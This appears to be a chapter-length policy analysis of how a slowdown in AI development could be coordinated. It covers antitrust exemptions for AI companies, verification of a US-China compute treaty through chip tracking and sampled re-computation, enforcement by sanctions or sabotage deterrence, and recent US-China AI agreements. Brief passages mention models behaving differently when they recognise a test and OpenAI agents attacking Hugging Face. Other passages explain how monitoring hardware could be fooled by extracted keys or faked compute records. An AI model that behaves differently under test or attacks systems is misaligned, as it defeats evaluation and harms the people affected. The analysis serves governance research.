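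David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he thinks the doctrine of ancillary restraints would protect agreements that prevent a catastrophe. This doctrine allows a restriction that a legitimate joint project needs, as when the seller of a bakery promises not to open another across the street. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety procedures that delayed releases as a side effect.

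A restriction that companies agree on can be unlawful even if they call their project safety work. Clubic recalls that carmakers worked together on reducing emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required, for which the European Commission fined them a total of about a billion dollars. AI companies that agreed on a common set of safety tests could similarly agree never to run any others.

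Legal risk makes a pact less credible as well as less attractive. US courts won't enforce an illegal agreement, so a company could not sue a rival for breaking it. The Justice Department also offers leniency to the first cartel member to confess, which rewards a company for betraying the others. In the earlier example of two developers, a pact worth 1 per period to each company held because its future value of 9 exceeded the gain of 4 from cheating. If antitrust risk reduced the pact's worth by 0.6 per period, its future value would fall to 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, which is less than 4, and both companies would have reason to cheat.

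### The waiver and its critics

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says the request covered talks about joint limits on the pace of development. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies later approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

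The government could protect them in several ways:

| Arrangement | What it offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance from the antitrust agencies | A statement of which conduct they consider lawful | States and private parties can still sue |
| A business-review letter | The Justice Department's view of a particular plan | States and private parties can still sue |
| Registration under an existing law on joint research | The rule of reason, and no tripling of damages | A bare agreement to slow down |
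| A new exemption from Congress | Protection from lawsuits, if Congress includes it | Possible abuse by the companies |
| A law that sets the pace itself | No need for competitors to agree | Someone in government has to set the limit |

The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, the agencies had taken comments on a replacement but not yet issued one. They still have a 2014 statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has suggested that existing law can accommodate safety cooperation and has invited AI companies to bring him specific concerns.

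Many current and former officials think an exemption is unnecessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, Woodward's predecessor under President Biden, as saying that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Chris Lehane of OpenAI likewise thought his company didn't need a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. They are probably right about companies sharing test results or warning one another of an attack. But a slowdown would need agreements about when to release a model or how much computing power to use for training, which the 2014 statement does not cover.

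The more serious objection is that the companies would abuse an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". A rule that costs every developer $100 million a year is a nuisance to the largest developers but may ruin a new one. If the largest write the rule together, they can choose one that suits them. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies with similar interests would write the rules for everyone. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the request a pretext for building a cartel.

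Ferguson, Gomez and Sacks show why the companies should not design or police a slowdown by themselves. But if the developers are in an assurance game, banning them from agreeing to hold back could still leave them all racing.

A government could meet much of the objection by approving the limits itself, publishing them and letting any developer join on the same terms. Congress could also make the exemption expire after a year. Parliament kept William III dependent by granting his taxes for short periods, and a company that needed its exemption renewed would have a similar reason not to misuse it. If an agency set the limits directly, the companies would not need an exemption, but the agency would have to know enough about their models to choose a sensible limit and be independent enough to resist their lobbying. It would also have no authority over developers in China.

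## Verifying an AI agreement between states

A limit on both American and Chinese developers would need an agreement between the two governments, and each would want to know whether the other was keeping it. This is hard to check because a data centre training a forbidden model looks from outside much like one answering customers' questions.

### What there is to observe

An agreement could limit several things, and each would require different evidence:

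| What the agreement limits | What each side has to find out about the other |
|---|---|
| Training | How many operations went into each new model, including work split between sites |
| Chips | How many AI chips it has, where they are, and how many more it is making |
| Research | What several thousand specialists are working on |
| Deployment | Which models are running, for what purpose, and with what safeguards |

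*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) assesses which agreements governments could already verify and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. Governments could already verify an agreement to pool resources in a joint project, since its members would see how the project used the resources. They could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but Harack and colleagues expected five years of work to make this possible. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even then, because the weapons move around and armies keep secret how they work.

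Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that had not yet gone through peer review, break the problem of data centres into four claims. Each government declares its large groups of AI chips and what they do. The other side then has to check that:

1. the declared chips really did the declared work;
2. that work obeyed the rules;
3. the declared chips did no other large-scale work;
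4. no other large groups of chips exist.

A government that wants to cheat will lie about whichever claim is hardest to check. Suppose inspectors would catch a lie about any of the first three claims nine times in ten, but would find a hidden data centre only two times in ten. The chance of detection, p in the inequality G ≤ p × (L + F), is then 0.2, however good the rest of the system is.

### Sixteen chips

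The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, has put numbers on such an agreement. Its draft treaty appears in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The rules for training a new model depend on how many operations it takes:

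- **Up to 10²²:** anyone may go ahead.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴:** the developer must show its code and data to the coalition's staff, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- **Above 10²⁴:** the treaty bans the training, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology.

The ban starts at a hundredth of the training compute at which California's law begins to apply. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and would have been illegal under the treaty. For models that already exist, the treaty bans further training above 10²³ operations.

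Inspectors can't watch every computer, so the draft lets people keep up to 16 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 without monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Suppose each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum in a standard 16-bit number format. In a year, they perform

16 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ operations.

That is a fifth of the cap, so someone secretly training a banned model on these chips would need five years.

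Scher and colleagues more cautiously assume that the chips use a coarser 8-bit format and run about two and a half times as fast. Sixteen unmonitored chips would then reach 10²² in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Training a banned model from scratch would still be impractical, but the rule on existing models is much weaker, because the same chips would reach 10²³ in 73 days.

### Finding the chips

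Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make the best ones. Scher and colleagues point out that TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential for producing them. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

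Chips that companies already own are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Yet at the speed they assume, 1,000 hidden chips would reach the draft's training cap in 12 days. The cap leaves some margin for this because they set it below the level at which they expected models to become dangerous.

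Under the draft, each country has 120 days to list its chips and move any group of more than 16 to a declared site. Inspectors could then count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of its earlier research says states could begin such inspections almost immediately with current technology. The inspected country has to let foreigners into its data centres and reveal the centres' locations, which would also help an enemy attack them. Baker and colleagues note that this danger didn't stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were.

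Chips could also report their location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow its location to a general area without anyone entering the building. But each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and someone who extracted the key could have another machine answer from the expected place while the chip worked elsewhere. MIRI says current chips can't reliably prevent a well-resourced attacker from doing this.

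*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for large data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so a violator may not need a large one.

### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors who have found the chips still have to check that they aren't being used for large training runs. One way is to make such runs impractical. Chips exchange far more data when many of them train a model together than when they answer users' questions. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow connections between groups. The inspectors would not need to see any code, and Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing equipment. But groups of that size would be too large for the draft treaty,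 since 128 H100s alone could reach its training cap in about three months.

Inspectors can use power meters and other sensors to check for undeclared work. They estimate how much computing the chips did, subtract the declared work and see whether anything is left over. This method reveals little about the models, but it is imprecise. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 10,000 chips perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations a year. A run of 10²⁴ operations is less than 1 percent of that, so an error of 1 percent could conceal it. Baker and colleagues accept that such sensors are best for agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. The sensors might therefore work for a cap of 10²⁶ operations, but not by themselves for MIRI's cap.

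Devices called network taps could instead copy a random sample of the data that passes between chips. They would show much more of what the chips are doing, but would also expose more secrets. The most thorough taps would also require manufacturers to redesign proprietary equipment that sits close to the chips.

The chips themselves could provide the most detailed evidence. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and that software could keep a signed record of the code and data used to produce each model. This is hard to secure against a government that owns the chip and can take it apart. Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. If the chips in use proved insecure, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

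Harack and colleagues add that nobody can inspect the whole structure of a leading chip without destroying it, so a Chinese official could never be sure that an American monitoring feature had no other purpose. They prefer separate devices, made with older manufacturing methods and simple enough for both sides to examine. They think these could be ready after as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart estimated that one tamper-resistant monitor would take up to two years to design and test, not counting the time needed to fit it to existing chips. Several months might be enough for a basic sensor, but the longer estimate is a safer guide for equipment that must withstand tampering by a government's engineers.

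### Repeating part of the work

A developer's records are useful only if they are true. Inspectors could test them by repeating some of the work, in a facility that both governments trust:

1. While the chips work, monitoring equipment produces a short code for each piece of data, called a cryptographic commitment. The code doesn't reveal the data, but it will no longer match if anyone changes the data later.
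2. The other government receives the codes, and the developer keeps the data.
3. Inspectors choose parts of the work at random. The developer sends the data for those parts, in encrypted form, to the joint facility.
4. Computers there compare the data with the codes, repeat the work and see whether they get the same results. They can also run secret tests on the finished model.
5. Only the verdict leaves the building.

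Random sampling works well against large-scale faking of records. Suppose a developer hides a banned training run by faking the records for 5 percent of its chips' work. If inspectors rerun n randomly chosen parts of the recorded work, their chance of choosing at least one fake is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64 percent for 20 parts and 95 percent for 60. If only 1 percent of the records are fake, they have to rerun about 300 parts to have a 95 percent chance.

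This assumes that a fake always looks wrong when inspectors repeat the work. But repeated work may match the original results only approximately, and a clever cheat might invent records of work its chips never did that still pass the test. Baker and colleagues list detecting such records as an unsolved problem. Sampling also can't reveal work that the developer left out of its records, so inspectors would still need the sensors or taps.

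The facility would handle a developer's most valuable secrets, including its models. In Baker and colleagues' design, the developer's side controls the building and everything that leaves it, while the other side supplies and operates the computers. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing of this kind "a tall order". Some of the technology exists. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has used chips' privacy features in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But Anthropic had no reason to attack the equipment, so the pilot doesn't show that these features would stop a hostile government.

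### Asking the people involved

Governments could get evidence from people much sooner than from new hardware. Baker and colleagues count 287 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-4 and 1,254 whom Google credited for Gemini. If each of 300 people had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 95 percent, compared with only 10 percent for ten people. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but a government that watched its engineers closely could frighten all of them at once.

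Baker and colleagues suggest regular meetings between employees and inspectors, so that a government can't keep a willing witness away. Inspectors could also interview people who don't intend to reveal anything and look for contradictions. Both methods risk exposing secrets unrelated to the agreement, so the parties would have to agree in advance on what inspectors may ask. The draft treaty offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, and cancels any contract that forbids them to speak. But as AI systems take over more of AI development, fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

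Intelligence agencies can use satellites, intercepted messages and spies without the other government's permission. Harack and colleagues think these methods help expose undeclared sites, but doubt that they can reliably and continuously track what a rival's data centres compute.

Under the draft treaty, a country has 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site and may face up to 20 of these inspections a year. But each inspection requires the consent of every member of an executive council, which at first consists only of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, as the Soviet Union could under the Biological Weapons Convention. A refusal would look suspicious even if it was meant to protect other secrets, as Iraq's obstruction of inspectors was.

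Several weak verification methods can be strong in combination. If three methods each have a 40 percent chance of catching a violation, and they fail independently, together they have a 78 percent chance. Combining methods also produces more false alarms. If each method falsely indicates a violation by an honest country in 5 percent of years, at least one will do so in 14 percent of years. Baker and colleagues would first request an explanation, and move on to closer inspection or a temporary shutdown only if doubts remained.

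### A limit that wears out

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year. If that continued, the draft treaty's limits would have to shrink just as fast to stop the same models:

| Years after signing | Training cap | Largest unmonitored group of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 |
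| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | Less than one |

By the third year, inspectors would have to monitor anyone who owned a single H100 chip. Scher and colleagues conclude that only a draconian system could last more than a few years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress would.

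The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on more efficient training, training across scattered sites, better AI chips, and kinds of AI that don't use machine learning. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Medium-sized training runs could use only methods on an approved list, so a new method would be evidence of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development.

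The treaty's limits on research are the hardest part to verify. Inspectors may notice if a well-known researcher disappears into a government laboratory, but research gives them no physical object to count, as chips do. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a different kind of AI. Such research is also the most likely to make a limit on chips useless.

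Baker and colleagues have a more modest goal because they don't think governments can prevent a given capability forever. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced models and gain time to prepare defences before others can match them. Limits on chip production could extend that time. This approach is more realistic, but it would not satisfy MIRI, which expects some dangers to have no adequate defence.

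Harack and colleagues assumed from the start that efficiency would improve rapidly and that developers could train large models across many small data centres, so they designed their system to cover small sites too. This deals with scattered training, but it means inspecting many more sites. It deals less well with efficiency, because inspecting data centres won't help once a powerful gaming computer is enough for training. Harack and colleagues warn that an agreement may have to cover the best consumer graphics chips or limit what those chips can do.

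### How long the preparations take

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought developing chip security that could withstand a capable government would take another two to five years. Manufacturers might then need about four years to make enough new chips, although adding the technology to existing chips could take only one or two. If the computing needed for a given model kept falling by two-thirds each year, it would fall by a factor of 9 in two years and 243 in five.

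Work on verification has moved slowly. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research. Sixteen months later, MIRI was still recommending research on secure chips and trusted computing facilities. Yet all these reports conclude that governments could build a working system if they tried hard enough. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Aaron Scher helped write several of them and Miles Brundage worked on both Harack's report and Baker's.

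A government might have little time to act. In 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 27 days after warning that the model might be at its Critical level in cybersecurity, while the draft treaty allows 120 days just to list and gather the chips. MIRI also says that AI capabilities in 2026 are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Even inspectors with complete access to a model might therefore be unable to tell whether it broke a rule against dangerous capabilities.

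Delay also makes verification harder. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance the development of superintelligence through ordinary use. Once models can do much of the research, inspectors also have to check what existing models are working on, which is far more intrusive than counting the operations in a training run.

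Governments in a hurry would have to rely on inspectors, whistleblowers and spies. The draft treaty requires chips to stay off if inspectors can't verify their use. An inspector can confirm that a machine is off without learning anything about the models it used to run. But a country that switched off its AI chips would lose the services they provide, so each government would have more to gain by keeping some running in secret.

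## Making violation costly in an AI agreement between states

Suppose inspectors find 10,000 undeclared chips training a banned model in an American or Chinese warehouse. The violator loses nothing unless another government responds, and any response also harms the government that makes it. A government's threat to respond deters cheating only if others believe it will accept that harm after a violation.

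### Quick penalties and safe ones

The main responses compare roughly as follows:

| Response | Cost to the country that responds | How soon it hurts the violator | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume its own AI development | A race it wanted to avoid | Months or years | Each side's progress alarms the other |
| Trade and financial sanctions | Lost trade | Months or years | Retaliation against its own trade |
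| Stop supplying chips | Lost sales | At once for rented computing, slowly for chips the violator owns | Retaliation against its own supplies |
| Cyber sabotage | Secret access that may not work twice | Days, if the access is ready | High if the victim identifies the attacker |
| Air strikes | Possibly a war | Hours or days | Highest |

A threat to resume development if the other side violates the agreement is easy to believe, because in Katzke and Futerman's example a country does better by racing when its rival is racing. But the violator would already have a head start, and a race may end in the disaster that the agreement was meant to prevent.

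Sanctions are safer than force but slow. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume in MIRI's draft treaty, 10,000 hidden chips would reach the training cap in 28 hours. Sanctions might make the violator regret building the model, but it would still have the model and could copy it to other sites. A government that wants to stop the training in time has to use force or rely on measures it arranged beforehand.

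A government can also announce its penalties in advance. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals an American model or attacks AI infrastructure. The detailed plan would be largely secret, and the public version would be deliberately less specific. This would leave officials free to adapt, but a penalty can't deter rivals who don't know about it, just as Schelling's buyer gained nothing from a bet the seller had never heard of.

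### What the draft treaty does to violators

Under MIRI's draft, a country that suspects another of cheating notifies that country and the treaty's executive council. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

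Five days is fast for diplomacy. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure, allows ten. But five days is still longer than the 28 hours in the example. The council would also start with only the United States and China as members, so it could find against one of them only if that country agreed or the rules required that country to abstain.

The draft gets around this by letting any member take Protective Actions alone if it has credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI hardware, and the council reviews them afterwards. Except in an emergency, a member should first try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publicly name its targets and say what would make it stop, and it must not use the attack to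 overthrow a government or annex territory.

Members also promise not to retaliate against a Protective Action that follows these rules. This promise is badly time-inconsistent, because the country that has to keep it will have just had its data centre bombed. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China do, so the threat of force is much more credible against a third country than against either of the treaty's leaders. The threat would still be useful, because Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to catch up within a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped.

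A member may leave the treaty with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. During that year it must hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment, and other members may still use force against it after it leaves. The chips act as a very large bond, but one that is hard to collect, because a country that leaves to race will want to keep its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on building weapons despite sanctions.

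They list three ways to collect such a bond without the departing country's help, though their draft uses none of them:

- American and Chinese officials could install switches that permanently shut down each other's chips.
- New chips could stop working unless several countries kept approving them.
- Important data centres could be in other countries, which could seize or destroy them.

If chips need regular approval to keep running, a violator's chips stop by default, so nobody has to decide to attack. But these hostages are far from ugly in Williamson's sense. In a crisis over Taiwan, for example, each government would gain by shutting down AI systems that the other's banks and factories relied on, even if neither had broken the AI agreement. A country that foresaw this would refuse to accept the switches or avoid relying on the chips.

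Scher and colleagues also considered getting rid of AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that wanted to cheat might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give sanctions time to work. They let chips remain because people benefit from existing AI models, but a violator could then move quickly, so the treaty has to depend more on the threat of force.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

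In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of force already exists without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They named their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers don't attack because each could destroy the other in return.

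A government whose rival is about to build superintelligence has reason to sabotage the project, whether it fears that the rival will dominate it or lose control of the system. It could start with spying and covert cyberattacks and go as far as physical strikes on data centres. If every government expects this response, the threat should deter them all from openly bidding for dominance. The proposal addresses North's question of why anybody would punish a cheat, since the government that attacks does so to protect itself.

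Critics object that it isn't clear what would trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney (2025) point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that governments must be able to monitor a red line and must have communicated it clearly. Their example is training a model that reaches a certain level of skill at cyberattacks. Even the developer may not know when a model has reached that level, as OpenAI's uncertainty about GPT-6 Astra showed, and a foreign intelligence agency would probably know less.

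MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) also objects to the unclear red lines and doubts that governments would carry out their threats. MIRI's own draft treaty permits air strikes, but ties them to limits that inspectors can measure, such as the number of operations in a training run.

A government also has to know how far its rival's AI development has progressed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise questions the assumption that great powers will recognise the threshold before a rival crosses it.

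A hypothetical example shows how dangerous poor visibility could be. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that a rival is secretly making a bid for dominance. Spies detect 70 percent of real bids, but they also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. Over 1,000 years, they would raise 35 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only 27 percent of alarms would be correct. A government would still attack after an alarm if it thought a successful bid would harm it more than about 3.7 times as much as launching the attack would. Governments that fear domination or extinction could easily think so. A rival that never made a bid would then suffer an attack about one year in ten, so it would have less reason to hold back.

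Any attack could also lead to a wider war. Barnett and Scher call the destruction of data centres a dramatic escalation from current US-China relations, and note that past sabotage has typically happened in wartime. *Against racing to AGI* says that deterrence can slow development without a war only if governments believe that pressing ahead would bring sabotage or escalation. It expects such an arrangement to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms keep changing what a dangerous project requires. But it also notes that an unrestrained race increases the risk of war, and that deterrence might give researchers more time to work on safety.

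*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. If so, governments face the danger of sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and they should try to make the situation more stable. The original proposal suggested agreeing on a ladder of escalation, being more open about AI projects, using AI systems to inspect them without revealing secrets, and building jointly controlled off-switches.

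This reply is persuasive about why a frightened government might attack, but less so about whether the prospect of an attack would prevent the project, because a developer could respond by hiding its data centres or putting them underground. The stabilising measures also require much of the cooperation and inspection that a treaty would. Without them, the argument is a better account of how an AI race could start a war than of how to avoid one.

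### Chips as a hostage

Withholding chips is less dangerous than bombing them, and the United States has unusual power to do it. Nvidia designs many of the best AI chips, and the US government decides which ones it may sell to China. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The new rules also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

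A government can't threaten to take away what it already withholds. Suppose unrestricted access to American chips is worth 100 to China, and existing controls deny it 70. If China could gain 50 by breaking an AI agreement, a threat to withhold the other 30 would not deter it. If the United States restored full access when China signed, China would have 100 to lose and would keep the agreement, provided it expected any cheating to be detected. But if Chinese factories learned to supply 60 of the 100 themselves, American chips would add only 40, and the threat of losing them would no longer deter China from cheating.

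Chips that the United States has already delivered are also poor hostages, because China could stockpile them and then cheat. Rented computing is better, since the owner of the data centre can cut off a customer the same day. By restricting rentals, the United States gave up some of this power over China. The restriction may still have been right if the main aim was to slow Chinese AI development, because rented chips help a rival until its access is cut off.

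Bessent said China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own supply, and that it was "probably many years behind". If he is right, the hostage will keep some value for years, though he has an obvious interest in saying American policy is working. The small number of orders suggests China would rather accept worse chips for now than depend on American ones. Each new restriction gives it more reason to do so, because a country that expects to lose its supply whatever it does has no reason to behave well.

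China can withhold supplies too. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and other critical minerals to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures against the latest chip rules. If each country can cut off supplies the other needs, both have more reason to be careful, but also a reason to find other suppliers.

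Most of the best chips come from Taiwan, which China claims. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an AI race would increase the chance of a crisis there turning into war. Export controls could add to that danger, because the fewer Taiwanese chips China receives, the less it would lose if a war stopped production.

### A promise to share

Countries can share the benefits of AI with those that keep the agreement, instead of threatening to take something away. Scher and colleagues would offer members of their treaty security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They model this on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose preamble says that peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all members. They also suggest pooling resources so that countries could benefit from AI without each building a complete programme. A country that relied on the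 pool would lose more if it cheated, and would have less equipment of its own to do it with.

A promise to share later is hard to believe if one side expects to pull far ahead, which is another case of the shifting-power problem. Suppose the leader promises its rival 30 a year from its future AI income, but once the leader is ahead, the rival will be able to hurt it by only 10 a year, for example by ending trade. The leader will then have no reason to pay more than 10. A rival that needs at least 20 a year to make restraint worthwhile will therefore reject the offer, even if the leader would gladly commit to paying 30.

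The leader could start sharing benefits with the rival while the rival can still retaliate, or give the rival part-ownership of data centres in a third country. But if the leader shares its best models or chips, it also helps the rival catch up. Income or new medicines would be safer to share, though the leader could stop supplying them once it no longer feared the rival.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a similar problem, in which other countries fear that AI will give the United States a decisive strategic advantage and consider attacking first. It suggests that the United States might avert such a war merely by making those countries more confident that it would not trample them. It leaves aside ways of avoiding the advantage, such as preserving a balance of AI capabilities. These would require the leader to give up more, but its promises would be easier to believe because the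 other countries could still punish it for breaking them.

### Letting a machine keep the promise

AI systems might help if a government could hand a promise to a machine that would carry it out. Game theorists call a simple version of this idea program equilibrium. Suppose Ann and Ben each let a computer program decide whether to help with the harvest, and each program can read the other first. Both choose a program that helps if the other program is identical and otherwise stays at home, so they both help and get 3 each. If Ann secretly switches to a program that always stays at home, Ben's program detects the difference and stays at home too, so she gets nothing.

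This works only because each program can read the other. If Ben had to take Ann's word for what her program would do, she could describe a helpful one, but run a selfish one and get 5.

Modern AI models are much harder to read than a short program. Scher and colleagues note that a model's behaviour emerges from training instead of from rules that engineers write, and that people can't say with certainty why it made a particular choice. Another government could test a model, but models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. The government would also have to check that the model it tested was the one in charge, and that the owner couldn't retrain or replace it. These checks need the same trusted hardware that inspectors would need to check a data centre.

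Automatic punishment would also respond to false alarms, and nobody could stop it. The idea may be safest in very simple devices, such as a chip that stops working when its licence runs out. Engineers from both countries could examine such a device far more easily than a large AI model.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The agreements the United States and China have reached are much more modest. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House didn't define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was also unclear what each country would have to tell the other (Berkowitz,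 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the talks involved no commitment to slow AI development.

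Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a broader version from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control. That version did not mention military decisions.

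| Undertaking | Where it appears | How the other side could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Hold regular talks on AI | White House fact sheet | The other side doesn't turn up |
| Communicate about AI incidents | White House fact sheet, without a definition | Only if it learns of the incident some other way |
| Exchange testing practices | Bessent's speech, as an expectation | Hard to tell, because nobody has said how much each side owes |
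| Keep humans involved in major military decisions | Bessent's interview | Almost impossible from outside |

None of these undertakings has a stated penalty. They provide for repeated meetings but do not define cheating in advance, and Keohane described both as aids to cooperation.

The incident channel could still be useful without a penalty, because both countries want to avoid an accidental war. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had attacked a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might have suspected the US government. Washington could have called to explain, but a government behind a deliberate attack would also call it an accident. Beijing would have had more reason to believe the explanation if Washington's earlier reports had been honest, or if Washington had supplied evidence that Beijing could check.

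The understanding on human control is partly self-enforcing, since leaders have their own reasons not to let a machine start a war, but the desire for speed creates a temptation to violate it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can act faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human who approves every recommendation in a few seconds is still "involved", and an opponent watching from outside could not tell this apart from real control. The US military has similar ambitions, and announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

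MIRI's staged plan for reaching a treaty begins with similar steps, including a joint declaration and direct lines between officials. Later, the two governments would notify each other before starting very large training runs. This would test good faith better than another general statement, because if a powerful new model appeared without notice, the other side would know something was wrong.

### Why neither government has agreed to slow down

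American officials object to a slowdown mainly because they think the United States is winning. "We must stay ahead," Bessent said in the same interview. He called Chinese models dangerous and argued that the best defence against cyberattacks using them was for American companies to keep working at the frontier. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and that he was open to moderate safety rules unless they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports.

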